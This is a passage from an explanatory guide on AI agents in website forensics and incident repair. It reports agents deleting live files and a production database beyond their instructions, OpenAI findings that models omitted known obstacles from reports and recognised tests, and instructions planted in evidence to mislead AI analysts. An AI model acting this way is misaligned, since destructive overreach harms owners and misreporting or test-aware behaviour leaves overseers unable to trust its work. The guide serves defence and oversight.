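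Allowing only fixed answers prevents the model from adding commands or misleading explanations, but it can still choose the wrong answer. In Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test, forged claims of authority misled the model more often with fixed answers than with marking alone. Nakajima's format did much better, possibly because it required reasons and indicators as well as a label.

**Extracting fixed fields with ordinary programs.** A conventional program can read the logs first and pass on only values that leave no room for a sentence. Suppose the upload request in the shop's log had a browser name containing several sentences addressed to AI analysts. The agent would receive only this:

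```
time=01:17:42  address=203.0.113.44  method=POST  path=PATH-3  status=200  browser=TEXT-9
```

The program should replace free text with consistent labels, as with redaction, and set aside any entry that does not fit the expected pattern. None of these studies measured this defence, but text that never reaches the model cannot influence it. However, the agent then cannot recognise an exploit hidden in a web address or judge a PHP script from a few fields, so some model has to read the script itself.

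One model can read the script without any tools and return only "malicious", "harmless" or "undecided", with line numbers. A second model can then plan the investigation and use the tools without seeing the script. The first model must not return free text, because a planted instruction could survive in its summary. The Flow Reporter design in the CyberSleuth study has this weakness, because one model summarises network traffic for another. Separating the models makes harmful commands less likely, but the first can still return a false verdict, which the second will probably accept.

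An investigator can check the agent's verdict by a second method. Planted instructions do not affect a signature scanner, and code parsing and string extraction also still work on files that contain them, according to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). In Cohen's case, an installation command in a package that should have contained only type definitions was suspicious whatever the model concluded. In the shop, a PHP file among the photographs that matches no official package needs an explanation even if the agent calls it harmless.

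The second route should be as different from the first as possible. Another language model is a weaker check, because the same text may mislead both models. With Nakajima's casual request, the planted text succeeded in at least 74% of trials on three of the four models. When Breitinger and colleagues gave the agent the photographs as well as the note, one of the two models tested was no longer misled by the note, but the other still was.

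The planted text can be a useful lead. In a PHP file, text addressed to AI analysts is strong evidence that someone hostile wrote or altered the file, and investigators can search other machines for the same words. But in an access log, it proves only that someone sent a request containing that text.

Breitinger and colleagues also propose testing the whole set-up with a harmless planted instruction before it handles real evidence. For the shop's test site, this could be a comment asking the agent to include a particular word in its report. The test can expose a weak set-up but cannot prove that one is safe, because an instruction that fails in all 20 runs could still have a true success rate as high as about 14%. Intruders can run such tests too. Commercial forensic products give every customer much the same prompts, so an attacker can buy a copy and adjust the wording of a planted instruction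 until it works.

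## How far the agent's findings and all-clears can be trusted

An agent can be wrong even if nobody has planted text to mislead it. When it wrongly calls a file malicious, a person can open the file and correct the mistake. A wrong all-clear is harder to catch, because there is no particular file to check and the owner usually stops looking.

### A blog that looked clean

In May 2026 a reader told a blog's owner that the site was showing a fake "I'm not a robot" test. According to the owner's account, lengrand.fr's *My blog was hacked and Claude and I just fixed it*, someone had mentioned something similar about two weeks earlier. The owner tried every device in the house, and a connection that appeared to come from the reader's location, but never saw the test. The owner then spent about an hour examining the server with Claude Code. Neither found anything wrong with the blog, which ran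 on the publishing program Ghost, and they concluded that the fault was on the readers' side.

After a third report, the owner realised that the affected readers all seemed to use Windows. The fake test appeared at once on a Windows computer. The owner then requested a page while posing as a Windows browser, found an unfamiliar script in the footer and traced it to the database, where it was in 148 posts. The owner had checked Ghost's own footer settings at the start, but the script was in a separate field of each post.

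Ghost normally sends that field to every visitor, so the script was probably in the page on the owner's other devices too but did nothing there. The owner had been looking for a pop-up, but checking the page's source for unfamiliar code might have revealed the script on the first day.

The blog was one of many. XLab, a research team at the security company Qianxin, had found more than 700 affected domains by 17 May, including sites at Harvard and Oxford. XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) describes how the attack worked:

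1. A flaw in Ghost, public since 19 February, let anyone read the database without logging in.
2. The attackers copied the Admin API key, which lets other programs edit the blog.
3. They used the key to add a script to the posts in bulk.
4. The script showed visitors a fake security check and told them to paste a command into Windows, which installed malware.

XLab found two groups at work. The second hid its web address by writing it backwards, and one of its domains began with "staticcloudflare". The blog's owner had found the infected posts by searching for `eralfduolccitats`, which is that string reversed, so this group probably infected the blog.

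How it got in is less certain. The owner suspected an unofficial add-on that let AI tools manage the blog, and didn't mention the flaw in Ghost. The posts' update times are 10 to 15 seconds apart, which suggests that a program edited them one after another through Ghost. Either a key stolen through the flaw or the add-on's key would have allowed that. The owner updated Ghost, removed the add-on and replaced all the keys, which dealt with both possibilities.

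The date of the break-in is also uncertain. The owner placed it on 16 May, when the posts last changed, but the earliest report came about two weeks before that. An update time records only the latest change, and XLab saw one group replace the other's script on the same site within a day, so the blog may have been infected earlier.

After the cleanup, the owner searched for the reversed word again and found no posts. That result rules out one script, but the site could still contain another. One site in XLab's survey disappeared from the list of infected domains between 10 and 17 May, yet it contained the other group's script when inspected.

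### SecRespond: ten compromised hosts

The blog shows that an agent can give a false all-clear, but not how often agents miss an intruder's traces. The closest large test is SecRespond, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026. They set up ten cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and broke into each over a network. They chose the attacks based on records from 372 real compromised servers. Each agent received a read-only copy of a server's disk, along with a security product's alerts and scan results.

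About 30–40% of the attack actions raised an alert. The rest left changes on the disk without raising one, so an agent that followed only the alerts would miss much of the attack. The agent had to report on the intrusion, the server's vulnerabilities and its unsafe settings, and write a plan to repair the damage.

Security experts divided the expected results into 280 checkpoints. Each could earn up to three points for detection and two for planning:

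| Score | One point each for |
|---|---|
| Detection | Reporting the problem; citing specific evidence; linking it to the right cause |
| Planning | Proposing a correct repair; covering side effects and checks afterwards |

An invented file or vulnerability reduced the detection score for that checkpoint to zero, and dangerous advice did the same to the planning score. Three language models graded every report, and the researchers averaged their marks. A human expert graded ten reports for each of 60 sampled checkpoints and came within one point of the models in 98% of cases.

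The results for some of the 23 models, in per cent, were:

| | Detection | Planning | Detection of intrusion artefacts | Detection of persistence mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers) | 79.0 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 58.0 | 86.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0 | 54.3 | 84.1 | 79.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 84.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 36.0 | 78.4 | 71.3 |
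| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4 | 32.9 | 61.5 | 38.4 |
| Average of all models | | | 75.4 | 58.8 |
| Conventional disk scanner | | | 43.6 | 2.1 |

Intrusion artefacts, such as malicious files, running malware and the intruder's addresses, often raise alerts, whereas a persistence mechanism may do nothing until the next restart or login. The scanner matched files against known malware and settings against fixed rules, so it was unlikely to recognise a scheduled task made of ordinary commands. The alerts gave the agents an advantage, but are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 58.8% and 2.1%.

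One of the ten servers resembled the shop. The intruder had entered through a Java web application and hidden two webshells among its style sheets and scripts. Most models found both webshells but largely missed a backdoor in the database, where the intruder had installed a library of extra functions. On another server, only models in the GPT series found a planted login key and a script that ran at each login. On several servers, hardly any model earned points for a full search for persistence mechanisms.

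No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any server. Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, mainly because the plans stopped after the obvious repair. For example, a plan might delete a malicious program but leave the stolen passwords in use.

Even the 79.0% doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.7 missed 21% of the problems, because a checkpoint can earn partial marks. With 100 checkpoints, a model would score 79% if it earned full marks on 79 and nothing on the rest, or if it found all 100 problems but lost one of the three points on 63 of them. Some checkpoints also concern weak settings or the order of events, which have little to do with whether an implant remains.

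Wang and colleagues tested models released before the summer of 2026, so their results don't cover newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Among the models tested, newer versions usually scored higher, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash. An owner who uses a current model can expect some improvement, but nobody has measured how much.

### Confident wrong answers

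*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) gives more detail about how agents fail. Its benchmark has 229 questions across 25 exercises from platforms that train security analysts. The exercises cover network recordings, copies of memory, malware, phishing and server logs.

The researchers removed names that might help a model recall a published solution. They also rewrote leading questions. For example, they asked whether anyone had scanned the network for open services and, if so, from which address, instead of asking which address had scanned it. The agent could run forensic tools, read a summary of the results and try again until it answered, gave up or ran out of steps.

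| Model | Average share of questions answered correctly | Exercises fully solved, out of 25 | Questions answered wrongly | Questions abandoned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 8 | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 | 14.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 | 23.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 | 19.2% | 26.2% |

(The rows don't always add up to 100%, because the first column is an average over exercises.)

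GPT-4o abandoned about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5 almost never gave up, and about three-quarters of its failures were wrong answers. GPT-5's mistakes are harder to notice, because an investigator can see which questions an agent abandoned and look into them, but a wrong answer looks the same as a right one.

An investigation also consists of many steps, so an agent can answer most questions correctly and still have a low chance of getting the whole case right. The exercises have about nine questions each. If every answer had an independent 82% chance of being correct, an agent would solve about four of the 25 exercises completely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight, probably because its mistakes were concentrated in some of the exercises. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious file from a network recording will also fail the later questions about that file.

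Some of the exercises may have been in the models' training data despite the rewriting, so Jajodia and colleagues also used exercises published after the models' training ended. On these, GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41 of 68, including eight of 14 in a case about a malicious WordPress plugin. These results suggest that the scores did not mainly come from memorization.

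The study also tested whether the agents could tell false alarms from real attacks, using 135 alerts with short network recordings. GPT-5 recognised all 80 false alarms but also dismissed three of the 55 real attacks. That is a miss rate of about 5%, though the true rate could be as high as 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed only one real attack but treated seven harmless alerts as attacks.

This comes closer to measuring wrong all-clears than SecRespond does, but the task was easier. The recording was short and the alert described the suspected attack, whereas in the shop no alert would have directed the agent to the page footer. *From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026), a research paper on agents for forensic triage, likewise distinguishes tools that summarise an alert from investigations, which usually need more than a fixed summary.

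Newer agents with better harnesses may find more. A judge in the SANS Institute competition ran the winning agent, Mulder, on a test disk, and it found 119 of 143 traces of compromise (83%), though this was a single run on one disk.

### What an all-clear is worth

The value of an all-clear depends on how likely a compromise was beforehand. Suppose the owner of a site thinks that there is an even chance of a break-in. Suppose also that the agent passes 30% of compromised sites by mistake (its miss rate) and 95% of clean ones. If the agent passes this site, the chance that it is compromised is:

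```
compromised, and the agent passes it:   0.50 x 0.30  =  0.150
clean, and the agent passes it:         0.50 x 0.95  =  0.475
chance of compromise after a pass:      0.150 / (0.150 + 0.475)  =  24%
```

The all-clear has roughly halved the owner's doubt. The result changes a great deal with the starting point:

| Chance of compromise beforehand | After a pass, with a 10% miss rate | After a pass, with a 30% miss rate | After a pass, with a 50% miss rate |
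|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 90% | 49% | 74% | 83% |

The blog owner's case was nearer the bottom row, because two people had independently described the same fake test and a compromise was already likely. If the chance of compromise was 90% before the search, it would still be 74% after an agent with a 30% miss rate found nothing. The two reports should have counted for more than an hour of searching without a result.

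These miss rates are only examples, and benchmark scores cannot replace them. Every server in SecRespond was compromised, and the agents were told so in their instructions. They therefore never had to decide whether a break-in had occurred, and without clean servers the benchmark could not measure how often they would raise a false alarm. An agent told that there is something to find may also search harder.

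The owner also has to know what the all-clear covers. To declare a compromised server untouched, an agent has to miss or misjudge every trace of the intruder. To declare it clean after a repair, the agent only has to miss one implant. The shop has three. If the agent has a 70% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all three is:

```
0.70 x 0.70 x 0.70  =  34%
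```

At least one implant would remain after two out of three such investigations, so an agent can be useful for discovering a break-in but unreliable for confirming that it is over.

An investigator can estimate the agent's miss rate with the test sites described earlier, provided that some of them are clean and the agent doesn't know which. This takes many sites, because an agent with a miss rate of 10% would still have about a 5% chance of catching the intruder on 29 compromised sites in a row. A perfect score on those 29 sites would show only that the miss rate is probably below 10%. The sites should also contain different implants, because 29 runs on one site mostly show how well the agent finds that site's implants.

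A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model works more carefully in a test, the measured miss rate will be lower than the rate in real investigations. Realistic customers, old plugins and untidy files make a test site harder to recognise.

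### Gaps that the agent does not report

An all-clear also depends on the agent having done the search it describes. Suppose the shop's agent looks for requests to the webshell with this command:

```
grep -r "img_204" /evidence/logs 2>/dev/null
```

The command searches every file in the log folder, but it cannot read text inside compressed files, and most of the older logs are compressed. The last part of the command discards error messages, so the agent will not learn that its account lacked permission to open one of the other logs. The output is empty, just as it would be if a complete search had found nothing, and the agent may then write that nobody ever requested the webshell.

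Sometimes the agent encounters a problem but leaves it out of its report. In the safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol that thezvi quotes, OpenAI said that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In the shop, such an obstacle could be a log the agent couldn't open. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so such omissions can become more common even when a model is no worse overall.

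Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of an earlier model partly because the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done.

Neither result comes from forensic work, so it is unknown how often an investigating agent would hide a gap. But missing logs, damaged archives and unreadable files are normal on a compromised server, so an investigator should expect the agent to leave some of these gaps unreported.

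Summaries can also create gaps. Jajodia and colleagues' agent split long outputs into pieces and summarised them before deciding what to do next. With GPT-5, this raised the score for memory analysis from 65% to 76%, because memory-analysis tools produce enormous outputs. It lowered the score for malware analysis, where the inputs were often short, from 77% to 76%. Short outputs are therefore better left whole, and the harness should keep the full version of any output it shortens.

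The harness can detect many gaps without relying on the agent. For example, `grep` exits with code 1 if it finds no match and 2 if it meets an error, even when the command discards the error message. The harness can record this code and flag any empty result that came with an error. It can also compare the list of evidence files with the files the agent's commands opened.

### A list of what the agent searched

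Asking an agent whether it has checked everything invites a simple yes. It is better to prepare a coverage list, which names each part of the evidence and shows what the agent did with it. The investigator writes the list before the search starts, and the harness fills in as much as it can from its own record. For the shop it might look like this:

| Evidence | What the agent searched | What remains unsearched |
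|---|---|---|
| Site files | All 20,000 hashes; the full text of 1,388 files that matched no official package | 12 files that a plugin's seller had encrypted |
| Database | All tables in the dump | Stored routines and scheduled events, because the dump left them out |
| Scheduled tasks and services | Every account's tasks, system timers and start-up services | Nothing known |
| Accounts and login keys | Shop administrators and server accounts | The hosting company's control panel |
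| Web logs | 4–18 October; 20 October–3 November | 18–20 October; everything before 4 October |
| Memory | The list of processes | The memory copy itself |
| Pages as visitors see them | The home page on one Linux computer | Other pages, Windows and phones |

This list does not support an all-clear. Someone can still export the database's stored routines and examine the copy of memory, so the owner can decide whether those gaps are worth closing. The gap in the earliest logs will remain because those logs no longer exist.

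Written procedures can improve an agent's coverage. Wang and colleagues gave some models a professional response team's general routines and report templates. The routines did not name any of the files or flaws on the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7's score for detecting persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score for them from 49% to 75%. On the server that mined cryptocurrency after a password-guessing attack, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%.

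Some of the gain may come from the templates, which would lead models to include the details that earn points. But the improvement in detection suggests that the models could have found many of the implants they had missed if they had looked in the right places.

Procedures can also narrow a search. With the same routines, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on the Java server described above and by 11 on a server attacked through Docker. The researchers think the model stopped at the end of the listed categories, although the intruder had left traces elsewhere. The investigator should therefore treat the coverage list as a minimum and reserve part of the session for the agent to look for anything unusual that the list does not mention.

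### A table of claims and evidence

A coverage list shows where the agent looked. A claim table shows why it reached each conclusion, by linking the conclusion to a file, the file's hash and the command that produced the evidence. Part of the shop's table might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Conclusion | File and SHA-256 | Command | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled task rewrites the webshell every ten minutes | `/etc/cron.d/photo-cache`, `5d20...a7f3` | `cat`, then the agent's decoder | Confirmed |
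| 203.0.113.44 uploaded the first known copy | October `access.log`, `b61e...08cc` | `grep "12/Oct/2026:01:17"` | Probable |
| The intruder changed the footer through the administrator's account | Database change log, `2f94...d11a` | `mysqlbinlog`, limited to 01:26–01:27 | Possible |
| Nobody had access before 4 October | None | None | Unknown |

A program can rerun the hashes and commands on a fresh copy and send a conclusion back to the agent if the output differs. Camel, the agent that placed third in the SANS competition, can trace its findings to the exact scripts and commands that produced them, according to the SANS Institute.

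The program cannot determine whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, the change log in the third row does not show whether the intruder used the administrator's account or the webshell. A person has to notice this, and requiring the agent to name the best competing explanation for each conclusion helps.

The last row shows why an all-clear needs different treatment. No file can prove that an intruder was absent. Only a thorough search of records that would have shown an intruder can support that claim, and here those records are gone. Without the empty cells, a reader might mistake "no evidence of access before 4 October" for a finding.

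The grades need fixed meanings, because a model may use words such as "confirmed" loosely:

- **Confirmed:** a person has repeated the test, or two records agree that the intruder could not both have altered.
- **Probable:** the evidence fits together and no other explanation fits nearly as well, but an intruder could have changed the records.
- **Possible:** the evidence fits, and so does at least one other explanation.
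- **Unknown:** the necessary records are missing, or nobody has examined them.

The upload is only "probable" because both the log and the file dates came from the shop's own server. A matching record from an outside filtering service would make it "confirmed".

The test sites can show whether the agent's grades are reliable. If it labels 20 conclusions "probable" and 12 turn out to be true, the investigator should read that label as about a 60% chance of being true. Percentages written by the agent need the same check, because they can look more precise than words without being more trustworthy.

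SANS requires a trained responder to validate the findings of Protocol SIFT, its research project on forensic agents. Checking the findings on every file may be impractical for a small shop. The reviewer can concentrate on conclusions that would change a decision, such as the entry point, the date of the first access and any claim that the server is clean.

### Running the investigation again

A second run can catch mistakes that a claim table misses. It should start from a fresh copy of the evidence, in a new session without the first agent's conclusions, because an agent that has read the first report may only look for evidence that supports it.

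Repeated runs of the same model can differ. Jajodia and colleagues ran their exercises three times with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The scores were fairly stable, but the agents did not always use the same commands, and one wrong command could lead to a different result. GPT-4o varied more on the harder exercises.

In the earlier calculation, one pass reduced the chance of compromise from 50% to 24%. A second pass would reduce it further:

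```
compromised, with two passes:   0.50 x 0.30 x 0.30  =  0.045
clean, with two passes:         0.50 x 0.95 x 0.95  =  0.451
chance of compromise:           0.045 / (0.045 + 0.451)  =  9%
```

This holds only if the two runs make independent mistakes. If both agents search the files and ignore the database, the second run adds almost nothing. On the blog, the owner and Claude Code agreed, but they had worked together and neither had seen the site on Windows.

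The second run should therefore differ from the first in more than its random choices. For the shop, it could use a model from another company and start with the database instead of the files. SecRespond offers some support for changing the model, since Qwen3.7 Max was best at finding persistence mechanisms and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at finding unsafe settings. GPT-5.5 had a lower overall detection score than Claude Opus 4.7, but only the GPT models found the login script and planted key on one server.

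The investigator should combine the findings from both runs and examine each disagreement, because a majority vote would discard a correct finding that only one model made. Extra findings bring more false alarms, as the tests on files and logs showed, but a person can check a short list of suspicious items more easily than an all-clear.

An agent can also try to disprove its own conclusions. In the SANS competition, the second-placed agent, TRUDI, rejected its initial briefing when the evidence did not support it, and another finalist withdrew four false findings after investigating again. These examples suggest that agents can correct some of their own false alarms. They are weaker evidence that agents will catch implants they missed, since an agent cannot reconsider a finding it never made.

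It is also useful to test the whole system on unfamiliar cases. The SANS judges reran the finalists on cases the teams had never seen, because a team can adjust an agent until it performs well on familiar data. An owner choosing between products can ask for results from such tests, including a list of what the agent missed.

### Looking at the site as a visitor

Investigators should always check the site from outside as well as searching the server. In the blog's case, a single visit from a Windows computer revealed what an hour of work on the server had missed. An outside check also works when investigators don't know where the script is stored. Checking the whole payment process from outside might have exposed the skimmer that ran for 92 days in a shop's database.

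A quick visit can still miss the script. In the campaign that XLab studied, one group used a commercial service that checked each visitor's browser, time zone, graphics card and touch support, then showed the fake test to likely victims and a harmless page to researchers and search engines. A newer version of the group's script also ran only once in each browser, so a second visit with the same browser would show nothing.

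For the shop, an investigator could vary the visit in several ways:

- use real browsers on Windows, a Mac and a phone, with a new profile for each visit;
- connect from a home or mobile network as well as a data centre;
- arrive through a search result or an advertisement, and also by typing the address;
- open product pages and go through the checkout with a test card.

Each visit should use a disposable machine with no personal accounts, because the page may attack the browser. The investigator should not follow any instructions the page displays. A program can record every address from which the page loads code, and the owner can compare the list with the services the shop uses.

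The investigator should also save the page's source and search it for unfamiliar scripts. This matters most when a script hides its behaviour, because the code that starts the attack usually has to reach the browser before it can control what the visitor sees. If the server sends the code only to some visitors, however, the source may be clean on one visit and infected on the next. Comparing the source from several kinds of browser can reveal this.

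An outside visit cannot detect a webshell that waits for a secret cookie or a task that only steals passwords. It tests one part of the coverage list, and the final statement to the owner should name the other parts too. Suppose the shop's investigator has now exported the missing database routines, searched the memory copy and tested the site from several devices. The statement might read:

```
Question:         Does the intruder still have a way in?
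Answer:           We found no remaining implant after removing three.
Confidence:       Probable, based on two runs with different models.
Checked:          Files, database, tasks, accounts, memory, visitors' view.
Not checked:      12 encrypted plugin files; the hosting control panel.
Cannot be known:  Whether anyone had access before 4 October.
Would change it:  A new unknown file, login or script on any page.
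Next check:       Ten minutes after reopening, then daily for two weeks.
```

The ten-minute check is there because the shop's scheduled task restored the webshell at that interval. The owner can also see that the control panel's login records and a readable copy of the plugin would strengthen this answer more than another search of the same files.

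## Turning findings into changes that a person approves

So far, the shop's agent has only read copies of the evidence. Repairing the shop means changing the server that customers use, where one wrong command could delete orders or restore the webshell. An agent can draft the changes quickly, but the drafts need checking. In SecRespond, every model scored lower on planning repairs than on detecting the damage. It is safer for the agent to propose each change, a person to approve it and a separate account to carry it out.

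### From a finding to a patch

For files, the proposal is a patch, which lists the exact lines to add and remove. The shop's repair could go like this:

1. **Edit a working copy.** The agent gets a fresh copy of the site's files on a machine that cannot log in to the live server. The evidence copy stays read-only.
2. **Produce the patch.** An ordinary program compares the edited files with the originals, so the patch includes any change that the agent forgot to mention. The agent adds its reasons and evidence.
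3. **Review it.** A person reads the patch and accepts it, edits it or sends it back.
4. **Test it on staging.** A staging site is a private copy of the shop with invented customers. The investigator applies the patch there and checks that the weakness has gone and the shop still works. If the tests lead to a new version, the reviewer reads that too.
5. **Apply it.** A deployment program, running under an account that the agent cannot use, checks that the patch's hash matches the approved version and then changes the live site.

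The working copy must have no connection to the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that point to another location), which led back to the live files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to restore them. Links on a Linux server can cause similar accidents, so it is safer to put the copy on a separate machine than in a separate folder.

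Staging needs the same separation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working on the company's staging environment and tried to fix a problem with a password or key by deleting a storage volume, which held the database. It had instructions not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing outside the model stopped the deletion.

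*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the hosting company Railway, explains that the agent could do this because it had found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole hosting account. Railway later recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can cancel them. In the shop's case, the agent's machine should contain no working token or password for the live server, the hosting account or the backups.

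### A patch for the photo-upload form

The shop's form saved each photograph under the name that the visitor chose, which is how `img_204.php` got onto the server. The agent might propose this repair:

```diff
--- a/shop/upload.php
+++ b/shop/upload.php
@@ -14,3 +14,8 @@
 $photo = $_FILES['photo'];
-$name = $photo['name'];
+$types = ['image/jpeg' => 'jpg', 'image/png' => 'png'];
+$type = mime_content_type($photo['tmp_name']);
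+if (!isset($types[$type])) {
+    exit('Please upload a JPEG or PNG photograph.');
+}
+$name = bin2hex(random_bytes(8)) . '.' . $types[$type];
 move_uploaded_file($photo['tmp_name'], "photos/$name");
```

```
Reason:       Visitors can upload a PHP script and run it.
Evidence:     Access log, 12 October, 01:17:42 and 01:17:51 UTC.
              A sealed copy of the form accepted a harmless PHP file.
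Side effect:  The form will reject WebP and HEIC photographs.
Undo:         Apply the patch in reverse, which reopens the weakness.
```

The patch removes the lines marked with a minus sign and adds those marked with a plus sign. The new code determines the file's type from its contents, rejects anything but two kinds of image, and gives the file a random name with an extension that matches its type.

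The reviewer should check several things:

- **The starting point.** The live `upload.php` should have the same hash as the copy that the agent edited. Otherwise someone has changed it since.
- **Every added line.** The agent has read files that an intruder wrote, so a planted instruction could have influenced the patch. New web addresses, calls that run code and edits to unrelated files need particular attention.
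- **The evidence.** The reviewer opens the two log entries instead of relying on the agent's description.
- **Whether the repair works.** A file can begin like a JPEG and contain PHP code further on, so the type check alone is not enough. The new name gives better protection, because a web server normally sends a file ending in `.jpg` to the browser without running it.
- **What the patch leaves open.** Other forms may have the same weakness. The reviewer could also ask for a server setting that blocks PHP in the photograph folder, which would stop a script that arrived by another route.

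On staging, the investigator would upload a JPEG, a PNG, a harmless PHP file and the same PHP file renamed to end in `.jpg`. They would also try an oversized photograph. PHP supplies no temporary file for it, so in current PHP versions the new type check fails with a technical error instead of a useful message. The agent can add a check for this case, and the reviewer then reads the revised code.

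### What a file patch cannot express

A patch can delete the shop's webshell and the scheduled task, which is an ordinary file in `/etc/cron.d`. But the footer script is in the database, and many other scheduled tasks are stored in a database or a hosting company's control panel, where a patch can't change them. Changes to a database or control panel need their own form of proposal, with a backup and a way to undo the change where one exists.

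| Change | What the reviewer approves | Backup and way back |
|---|---|---|
| Database rows | A script and the number of rows it should change | A copy of those rows |
| Accounts | A list of accounts to disable or delete, and who takes over their content | An export of the accounts; disable first and delete later |
| Sessions | Logging out every user at a set time | None needed, because users can log in again |
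| Scheduled tasks outside the files | The full list, with the tasks to disable | The saved text of each task |
| Running processes | The process number, program and start time | A saved copy of memory; restart a legitimate program if someone stops it by mistake |
| Leaked keys | Each key, the programs that use it and the order of replacement | None once the owner has revoked the old key |
| Caches | Which stored pages to clear | None needed, because the cache fills again |

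A process's start time matters because Linux reuses process numbers. By the time someone approves stopping process 4182, that number may belong to another program.

If the owner revokes the payment provider's key before installing a new one, the checkout stops working, but until the old key is revoked, the intruder can keep using it. The checkout is already closed, so it makes sense to revoke the key at once.

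For the footer, the agent could write this script for MySQL:

```sql
-- 1. Preview. Expected result: 1. Stop if it differs.
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM page_texts WHERE body LIKE '%cdn.example/f.js%';

-- 2. Backup.
CREATE TABLE repair_backup AS
  SELECT * FROM page_texts WHERE body LIKE '%cdn.example/f.js%';

-- 3. Change.
START TRANSACTION;
UPDATE page_texts
   SET body = REPLACE(body,
       '<script src="https://cdn.example/f.js"></script>', '')
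 WHERE body LIKE '%cdn.example/f.js%';
-- 4. If exactly 1 row changed: COMMIT. Otherwise: ROLLBACK.
```

The first command changes nothing. If it returns 340 instead of 1, either the intruder changed more pages than the agent found or the search is too broad. The change runs in a transaction, so it isn't permanent until someone runs COMMIT, and ROLLBACK cancels it. The backup table has to be created before the transaction starts, because creating a table in MySQL automatically commits any open transaction. The backup table contains the malicious tag, so the owner should export the table and then delete it from the live database.

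WordPress stores many settings together with the length of each piece of text. A plain replacement changes the text but not the recorded length, which can make the setting unreadable. WP-CLI's search-and-replace command corrects the lengths and can preview the number of replacements.

Loading the September database backup would also remove the footer script, but it would erase every order since then.

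### The order of repair

After containment and preservation, responders usually remove the persistence mechanisms first, then the other malicious files and database entries, and finally replace the credentials. The operator at anchor.host follows the same order. In the shop, removing the scheduled task first prevents it from restoring the webshell.

Some malware has many more ways to restore itself. *Warning* (2026), by the security company Monarx, describes a campaign with four components. Every six minutes, one of them compared the others with a list of hashes from the intruder's server and downloaded a new copy of any that someone had changed or deleted. Monarx's *The WordPress infection that rebuilds itself faster than you can delete it* (2026) covers a later campaign with nine mechanisms that could each restore the main file, in places such as the active theme, the database and WordPress's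 scheduled tasks. One check reacted when the main file shrank below its expected size, so even a partial deletion could trigger a repair.

With such malware, no order of deletion is safe while the copies can still run. Monarx therefore advises taking the site offline or disabling PHP before deleting the main file. For the shop, the investigator would also stop the service that runs scheduled tasks. The order of deletion matters much less once no part of the malware can restore another.

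In the later campaign, the malware installed a service worker in the browsers of administrators who visited the site. A service worker is a script that a browser keeps and can run in the background, and this one could use an administrator's session to reinstall the malicious plugin through the normal upload page. A correct server patch would not remove it, so every administrator has to clear the site's data from every browser they have used.

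Experts differ on when to change passwords. Maunder, who founded the WordPress security company Wordfence, recommends changing all of them before the malware scan. Stolen passwords then stop working early, but the malware in the later Monarx campaign recorded administrators' passwords as they logged in, so it could have captured the new ones. Changing the passwords in two stages avoids this. During containment, the owner uses a clean computer to replace the hosting account's password, which a script on the site normally cannot read. The owner replaces the site's own passwords and keys after removing the malware.

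### Cleaning or rebuilding

Cleaning removes the malicious parts from the existing site, so it works only if the investigator finds all of them. A rebuild starts with an empty server and adds only parts from trusted sources, so it can remove an implant that nobody has found. However, it takes longer, and the owner needs a trusted source for every part.

A full rebuild is the better choice for the shop because the intruder probably controlled the whole server. The scheduled task was in `/etc/cron.d`, where normally only root, the Linux account with full control, can write. The intruder could therefore also have changed system programs or login settings, and cleaning the site's folders would not undo those changes.

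On a new server, most of the shop's files can come from official packages. The owner can download the paid plugins again, but the shop's own code needs a full review. The owner also has to copy the photographs and the database. The footer script would come with the database, and the old upload form would come with the shop's own code, so the rebuild still needs both repairs above.

According to Monarx, the safest option is to restore a clean backup from before the infection and replace all credentials at once. Few owners can be sure they have one, and the shop's missing logs make it uncertain whether even the September copy is clean.

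Cleaning can be enough when the intruder had only limited access and most files match official copies. Even then, replacing whole components is safer than editing out suspicious lines. Maunder advises deleting a plugin's entire folder and reinstalling it, because deleting only some of its files may leave the site unusable. *Eliminate Web Shells*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that intruders often install further tools, so they may still have access after a webshell is removed.

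### RimuHosting's rebuild

RimuHosting's *WordPress malware removal is difficult* describes an agent rebuilding a customer's site in August 2026. RimuHosting is a hosting company that sells this service. The agent helped write the article, and an employee checked it against the session record.

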